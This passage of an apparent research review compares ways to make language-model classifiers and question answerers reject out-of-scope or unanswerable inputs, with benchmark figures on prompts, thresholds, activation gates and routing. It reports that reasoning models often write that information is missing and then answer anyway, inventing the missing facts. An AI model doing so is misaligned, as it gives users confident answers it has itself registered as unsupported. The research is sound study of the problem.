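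The finding concerns factual recall, where familiarity roughly indicates whether the model can answer. Familiarity does not show whether an input fits a list of labels, because a model may know a lot about football when every label describes a banking request. If familiar content also suppresses a tendency to decline in classification, it would do so whether or not the input fits a label, and the model would rarely reject either kind. Qwen2.5-14B behaved this way in relation extraction, but the other explanations fit that result equally well.

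Choosing a none label also differs from saying "can't answer", because the model is picking an entry from the list and may do so with complete confidence. To test whether familiarity affects that choice, researchers could give a model out-of-scope messages about well-known products and matching messages about invented ones. If familiarity matters, the model should reject the messages about invented products more often, even though neither kind fits a listed category.

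*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* examines the choice between answering and abstaining more generally, using three sets of questions and ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its internal score compares the options for the first word of the reply:

Δ = z_c − z_a

Here z_c is the model's score for the most likely first word of an answer, and z_a is its score for the most likely first word of an abstention, such as "unsure". The model leans towards answering when Δ is zero or more. Because Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, the study could identify which components raised or lowered it.

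In the median model, only about 5% of the components had a clear causal role. Those in earlier layers built up a preference for answering. Later ones pushed towards abstention on unanswerable questions, but often too weakly to reverse that preference. A tenfold increase in the output of the components that favour answering almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but even a thousandfold increase in the output of those that favour abstention barely reduced the answers to unanswerable ones.

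This supports the view that models often answer even when they have some information indicating that they shouldn't. But the study tested only question answering, and its examples of abstention are phrases such as "don't know" and "insufficient evidence". Different components may determine whether a model sorting inputs into categories chooses "none" from a list.

### Model size and reasoning

One might expect larger models to notice more often that nothing fits. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had answers nobody knows, a false premise or no single objective answer. Others left out necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A small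 Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample.

Kirichenko and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed enough uncertainty or pointed out a problem with the question, which is a much looser standard than choosing a none label. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers to nearly zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. They were nearly the same on average for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

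Larger models do somewhat better when the right option is missing. In Tam and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5 models correctly chose "None of the above" 27% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 53% at 72 billion. But the larger model also answered far more of the original questions correctly, so its accuracy fell slightly more, by 40 points compared with 36. The classification evidence is also mixed. In relation extraction, the largest Qwen2.5 rejected somewhat more unrelated pairs than the 14-billion-parameter version, while Llama 4 Maverick, by far the largest of Larson and Leach's four models, rejected the fewest scanned documents.

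Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining in *AbstentionBench*. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, the main focus of reasoning training. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers to solvable problems more accurate but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one set of mathematical problems. The models often invented information that was missing from the question.

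Published intermediate versions of the Tülu 3 models suggest that one cause may be training that rewards correct answers. Training on example conversations, and then on pairs of better and worse replies, mostly improved abstention, except when a question left out necessary context. The next stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding definite, correct answers makes models worse at handling questions that have no such answer. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument.

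The medical study suggests the opposite, since its two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy when "none" became correct. This may be because the tasks differ. A medical question with the correct option removed still contains everything needed to work out the answer, so careful reasoning can show that the answer isn't listed. If the question lacks a necessary fact, longer reasoning gives the model more opportunity to make one up. Sorting a message is more like the medical task, because the model has the whole message and could work out what kind of request it is before looking for a matching label. Reasoning is therefore more promising for classification than *AbstentionBench* suggests, but neither study tested it.

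A suitable prompt can restore much of the lost abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the question, that described when the model should abstain. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, and the share of abstentions that were correct did not fall significantly. They still doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

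More recent work suggests that reasoning models often recognise that a question can't be answered and then answer it anyway. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) tested three small Qwen3 models on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science, of which 404 were unanswerable. One condition added a two-sentence instruction to answer if the given information was sufficient and otherwise abstain. In another, they trained the model on a single problem, about the cost of a payphone call whose initial rate was missing. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model that was given the instruction, and over ten updates the trained copy learned to match it without the instruction. The table shows percentages for the 4-billion-parameter model.

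| Condition | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 47.0 | 0.0 | 90.6 |
| Two-sentence instruction | 74.8 | 0.6 | 90.3 |
| Training on one problem | 86.1 | 3.2 | 87.1 |

The instruction raised abstention by 28 points with almost no false abstentions. Training raised it by another 11 points but also led to more false abstentions. The rates in the table give a d′ of about 3.2 with the instruction and 2.9 after training. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 3.2 is based on only two false abstentions. Training therefore seems to have made the model more willing to abstain than the instruction did, without improving its ability to tell when it should.

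Li and Gu reach a similar conclusion with a different method. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before and after training. Without the instruction, the model wrote in its reasoning that something was missing, or that the question was otherwise flawed, for nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but it answered 42.7% of those questions anyway. After training, that share fell to 4.5%. When they restored the missing rate to the payphone problem and trained on that version instead, the model abstained on unanswerable questions about as often as it had originally, so the gain depended on the missing information rather than on extra practice with arithmetic.

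The two-sentence instruction resembles a none instruction, yet the none instruction in KNOW-NO raised GPT-4o's detection rate on BANKING77 only to about 6%. The models and scoring differ, but the difference in tasks may matter more. A model can't finish a calculation that is missing a rate without inventing a number, but it can always sort an input by choosing the nearest label.

Löwe and Silcock's experiment includes one clear case of a model detecting that no category fit and choosing one anyway, when it classified a request to change a PIN. Researchers could measure how common this is by having reasoning models sort out-of-scope messages and counting how often they pick a category after writing in their reasoning that none fits.

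## Taking the decision out of the classification prompt

Llama 3.1 70B judged a single proposed label well, but it often failed to answer "fallback" when given the whole list of labels. Other designs go further and leave rejection to a threshold, a second model or a program outside the model. Most of them also let the user set how readily the system rejects inputs, which a prompt can't do precisely.

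### Thresholds on a trained classifier's score

A trained classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each category. A user can combine the logits into one measure of confidence and reject every input below a threshold. Larson and Leach tried this with thirteen models trained on RVL-CDIP, using the same out-of-scope documents as in their test of prompts. One measure was the top probability, as in Chow's rule. Another was the energy score,

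E = log Σ exp(z_k), summed over all categories k

where z_k is the logit of category k. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two categories, logits of 2 and 0 give the same top probability (88%) as logits of 12 and 10, but the energy scores are 2.1 and 12.1. Energy can therefore separate a page that faintly resembles one category from a page that strongly resembles both.

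They set each threshold to accept 95% of the in-scope pages. The table shows the percentage of out-of-scope documents that each of seven models still accepted under the energy score. The in-scope pages are RVL-CDIP's own test pages in the first column of results and 1,002 pages from other sources, most of them newer, in the second.

| Model | What it reads | Accepted, RVL-CDIP pages as in-scope | Accepted, other pages as in-scope |
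|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | image | 19.8 | 74.8 |
| LayoutLMv3 | image, text and layout | 39.1 | 74.1 |
| VGG-16 | image | 42.2 | 90.7 |
| DiT-base | image | 49.5 | 85.2 |
| LayoutLM | text and layout | 83.4 | 59.5 |
| RoBERTa | text | 87.2 | 60.1 |
| BERT | text | 88.7 | 64.8 |

On RVL-CDIP's own pages, ten of the thirteen models accepted at least 49% of the out-of-scope documents. Donut did best by a wide margin, with a detection rate of 80% and a d′ of about 2.5. But with the other in-scope pages, its detection rate fell to 25% and its d′ to 1.0. Larson and Leach think the image models had learned what old tobacco-industry scans look like. The out-of-scope documents are cleaner and more recent, so the image models could detect them by their appearance until the in-scope pages looked modern too. The models that read only text, or text and layout, could not use this cue.

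On the newer pages, the best of the thirteen models detected only about 40% of the out-of-scope documents. Qwen 3 32B rejected up to 64% of them with a none label, but nobody measured its false rejections, so it isn't clear which approach is better.

The choice of measure also matters. When the in-scope pages were the newer ones, SigLIP 2, an image model not trained on RVL-CDIP, accepted 80.2% of the out-of-scope documents under the energy score but only 24.5% under a measure that gives more weight to small probabilities. When the in-scope pages were RVL-CDIP's own, it accepted 98.4% under that second measure, because it was unsure about many of those pages too. A user therefore has to choose both the measure and the threshold on in-scope inputs like those the system will receive.

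After retraining on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 accepted 47.9% of the out-of-scope documents with the newer pages, down from 74.1%. But its average top probability on out-of-scope documents rose from 0.83 to 0.88. The separation between in-scope and out-of-scope documents improved only because its confidence on in-scope pages also rose, from 0.96 to 0.985. A user who installed the retrained model but kept the old threshold could wrongly accept more documents.

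### Getting a score from a language model

*Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes two ways to get a score from a language model that otherwise replies with only a label. One is to ask the model to rate how likely each category is. The other is to read the model's probabilities for the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its reply and rescale those of the labels to add up to 1. If the list has a none label, its probability can serve as the score. For example, a bank could reject a message whenever that probability passed 20%, even if another label ranked higher.

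*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes a newer class of "decision models" that return a probability for every option without generating text. Rafe and Das caution that forcing an ordinary language model's reply into a fixed format doesn't make its probabilities meaningful. Larson and Leach tested one decision model, Jev, on the text of their documents. On the newer pages, Jev's top probability was higher for a random in-scope page than for a random out-of-scope one 86% of the time, about the same as for the trained text models.

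The score can also come from the model's internal activations. For questions about a document, *ELOQ* (2024) found that classifiers using a model's internal representations detected unanswerable questions better than asking the model directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, built a gate that works this way before the model writes anything. For each layer of the model, they train a simple linear classifier to separate in-scope messages from sample out-of-scope ones. They keep the layer that separates further samples best, then set the threshold on M new in-scope messages. If the user allows a false rejection rate of ε, the actual rate is at most

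ε + 1 / (M + 1)

With a budget of 5% and 99 calibration messages, that is 6%. The guarantee assumes that future in-scope messages come from the same source as the calibration messages, and it does not cover detection.

On BANKING77, with 38 categories listed and 39 hidden, a gate on Llama 2 7B caught 95% of out-of-scope messages and falsely rejected 18% of in-scope ones, a d′ of about 2.6. A threshold on the model's top output probability would have had to reject 97% of in-scope messages to catch as many. In Sali and Toraman's similar test, GPT-4o's d′ was at most about 1.8 when it chose from the whole list. But the comparison favours the gate, which learned from sample out-of-scope messages. If those samples came from the same hidden categories as the test messages, which the design seems to allow, the gate could do much worse on requests that nobody foresaw.

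Li and colleagues add a running test for a stream of messages. With a budget of 6% and an assumed out-of-scope rejection rate of 50%, each rejection multiplies a running total by 0.5/0.06, or about 8.3, and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.5/0.94, or about 0.53. If the total reaches 20, the gate is rejecting more messages than in-scope traffic would explain, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the test runs. A bank could use this to notice when customers start asking about something new.

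### Sending only uncertain inputs to a language model

Small classifiers need much less computing power than language models, so some systems use the language model only for difficult messages. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, first classify each message with DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT trained on in-scope messages. A separate score measures how poorly patterns from the training messages can reconstruct the new message. If the score is low, the system keeps DistilBERT's category. Otherwise, Llama 3.1 8B receives descriptions of DistilBERT's three likeliest categories and either picks one or labels the message out of scope.

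They fine-tune Llama for this choice without any out-of-scope messages, and five in-scope messages per category were enough. Each message yields two training examples. One pairs the message with DistilBERT's three candidates, and the right answer is the true category. The other pairs it with three random categories that exclude the true one, and the right answer is "out of scope". The second example uses a removed-label test for training, much like Hammer's altered function lists.

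On 6,492 real utterances from the company's own users, all sent to Llama, fine-tuning raised the detection rate from 40% to 70%, while rejection precision stayed at 51%. False rejections therefore rose almost as much as correct ones, from about 38 to 68 for every 100 out-of-scope utterances in the data. In-scope accuracy still rose from 77% to 86%, so the tuned model falsely rejected at most 14% of in-scope utterances. That limit implies that d′ rose by at least 0.4, so fine-tuning made the model better at telling in-scope from out-of-scope utterances as well as more likely to reject.

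On three public collections of chatbot messages, in-scope accuracy barely changed in one and fell by 5 or 6 points in the other two. Zaera and colleagues connect such losses to a weak first classifier. The training method may explain why. If DistilBERT's three candidates omit the right category for an in-scope message, a successfully trained Llama model will falsely reject the message as "out of scope". The random categories in the training examples are also easier to rule out than the three close candidates Llama is given in use. Replacing some of them with close neighbours of the true category might improve detection, but it would also bring back the problem of overlapping labels.

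Without fine-tuning, routing more utterances to Llama lowered the overall F1 score on the company's data, from 83.1% when few went to Llama to 74.8% when all did. With fine-tuning, the score stayed between 85.0% and 85.7% regardless of how many utterances Llama handled.

In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) sent uncertain inputs to language models that had not been fine-tuned. To measure uncertainty, they trained BERT five times on ten examples per category and checked how much the five versions disagreed. When BERT was used alone, it rejected every utterance with high disagreement. The combined system sent those utterances to a language model, along with either the full list of labels or a short list of BERT's most likely categories. Both lists included an out-of-scope label.

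One of their two test sets contains conversations with a hospital receptionist robot. The published accuracies and F1 scores imply the following counts.

| System | Correct rejections, of 27 out-of-scope utterances | False rejections, of 133 in-scope utterances |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 23 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B alone | 7 | 5 |
| BERT, then DeepSeek-R1 with the full list | 6 | 3 |
| BERT, then DeepSeek-R1 with the short list | 9 | 4 |
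| BERT, then Mixtral 8×7B with the short list | 15 | 32 |

BERT alone detected 85% of the out-of-scope utterances but also rejected 47% of the in-scope ones. When DeepSeek-R1 received the 86 utterances that BERT would have rejected, it rejected only 13 of them with the short list. This removed nearly all the false rejections, but also most of the correct ones. d′ was 1.1 for BERT alone and 1.4 for the combination, but with only 27 out-of-scope utterances, that difference is too small to show that the combination was better at telling out-of-scope utterances from in-scope ones. The main effect was that the system rejected far fewer utterances.

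On the other set, dialogue from television shows with 30 categories, BERT alone had the best F1 score for rejections of the systems tested, 49.4%, but its in-scope accuracy was only 10.5%. Adding DeepSeek-R1 with the short list lowered the F1 score to 29.5% and raised in-scope accuracy to 41.7%. People scored 62.8% and 64.3% on the same two measures, so the categories are hard to apply.

In both designs, routing can correct the small classifier's false rejections, but an out-of-scope message that the classifier confidently accepts never reaches the language model, so that error remains.

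### Withholding doubtful answers

Another approach lets the model answer every question and then withholds the answers that look unreliable. Two papers from October 2026 compare this with training the model to abstain. Both papers use only factual questions that have answers, so the systems had to catch the model's mistakes, not detect questions without a right answer.

Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write an answer, then showed it the question and answer and compared its scores for "True" and "False" as the next word. They used 500 questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts this comparison into a probability that the answer is correct. The system shows the answer only if this probability exceeds the user's threshold τ. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model, the *selector*, to do the same check, using 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. The table shows results in percent,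 averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

| Method | TriviaQA, answered | TriviaQA, answers wrong | NQ-Open, answered | NQ-Open, answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 74.1 |
| Original model's confidence | 20.2 | 23.0 | 10.7 | 63.6 |
| Learned selector | 30.9 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 43.0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions with fewer errors, so it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The selector and the curve both came from TriviaQA questions, and they didn't carry over well to NQ-Open, a different collection. As with the document classifiers, the threshold didn't mean the same thing on inputs from another source. At a threshold of 0.65, more than 65% of the answers should have been right, but only 54% were. Under the scoring rule that penalises errors, the selector did better than the original filter on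 NQ-Open but still worse than never answering. Automatic grading marked some valid answers wrong, but a partial check by hand didn't change this conclusion.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, ask what abstention training adds to a threshold. They compare the two at the same coverage, the share of questions answered. The error rate among the answers is then

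(W − G − H) / A

where W is the number of wrong answers before any intervention, G the net number that training corrected, H the number of wrong answers withheld and A the number of questions answered. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and withholds 400 answers, 320 of them wrong. It leaves 80 errors in 600 answers, or 13%. If training also corrects 30 answers on balance, the error rate falls to 8% although the model is no better at choosing what to withhold.

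In their experiments with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the gain from abstention training was mostly of this second kind. They tested TruthRL, which rewards correct answers, penalises errors and scores abstentions in between. On average, the original model got 84.3% of the questions that the trained model declined wrong. The figure was 84.6% when questions were instead declined using a threshold on the original model's *semantic entropy*, which is measured by sampling several answers and checking how much their meanings disagree. It was only 59.5% when the threshold was on the probability of the answer's words.

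They then trained the models only to answer correctly and put a threshold on a classifier that reads the model's activations. At the same coverage, this method had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. The advantage came from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. With the other two models, the threshold did slightly worse than TruthRL on average. The threshold also made coverage much easier to control, since one trained model can be set to any coverage. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

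Training for "none" can still be useful in classification. After fine-tuning, the Llama models in the routing system and in the experiment with exam questions both chose it more often, which helps if the original model almost never does. A similar filter for message sorting could propose a label, ask whether it fits, as Sali and Toraman's check does, and use the probability of "yes" instead of the written answer. The bank could then adjust the threshold without rewriting the prompt, but neither October paper tested this.

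### A gate outside the model

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain with a gate that needs only the model's text replies. The gate averages three signals between 0 and 1: how often three sampled answers agree, how similar the answers stay when the question is reworded, and what share of the answer's content words appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45. The system abstains if the model abstains or the gate blocks its answer.

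In a test of 100 questions with no supplied text, any answer counted as an error. The instruction alone made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain every time. GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62 questions, and the gate raised this to 100. But the test had no answerable questions, so it can't measure false rejections.

A second test of 50 questions included ten that the supplied text did answer. The gate blocked none of these for any of the three models. The instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each wrongly abstain on one, and the combined system repeated the mistake. Ten questions are far too few to show that the gate is harmless, since zero errors in ten would not be surprising even if the true error rate were 20%.

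Under the formula, the third signal is always zero when no text is supplied, so the other two must add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. The second signal counts shared words, so a correct answer in different words could fail. The gate may therefore have blocked the 100 questions largely because they came without text. It might also block many correct answers given from memory, a problem the test could not reveal.

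On ten questions where two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o consistently sided with one source, and the gate alone let through seven of its answers. A sorter that always chooses "getting_spare_card" for a customer who wants to activate a card would be just as consistent. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the combined system did no better on the 50 questions than the instruction alone, and it took about 22 calls to the model per question.

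### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Data | Extra work per input | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a trained classifier | its logits | labelled examples of every category | none | scanned pages |
| Gate of Li and colleagues | internal activations | in-scope and sample out-of-scope messages | one small calculation | text classification |
| Routing by Zaera and colleagues | weights of both models, for training | labelled in-scope messages | a language model call if uncertain | chatbot messages |
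| Routing by Castillo-López and colleagues | BERT's probabilities; text replies from the language model | ten examples per category | five BERT runs, and a language model call if uncertain | conversations |
| Filter and selector of Terven and colleagues | next-word scores; weights to train the selector | answers marked right or wrong | a second scoring step | question answering only |
| Thresholds of Zhang and colleagues | word probabilities, activations or several sampled answers, depending on the score | marked answers for the activation classifier and for accuracy training | from almost none to several more answers | question answering only |
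| Gate of Hintsanen | text replies | none for training | about 22 calls in all | question answering only |

A company that gets only text back from a hosted model can't use the methods that need activations, and it can use word probabilities only if the provider supplies them. It can still put its own small classifier in front of the model or ask a second question about the proposed label.

Setting any threshold also requires recent in-scope messages. If a threshold rejects 10 of 200 such messages, the measured false rejection rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be 3 points higher or lower. A bank that wants to keep false rejections below 1% would need thousands of in-scope messages.
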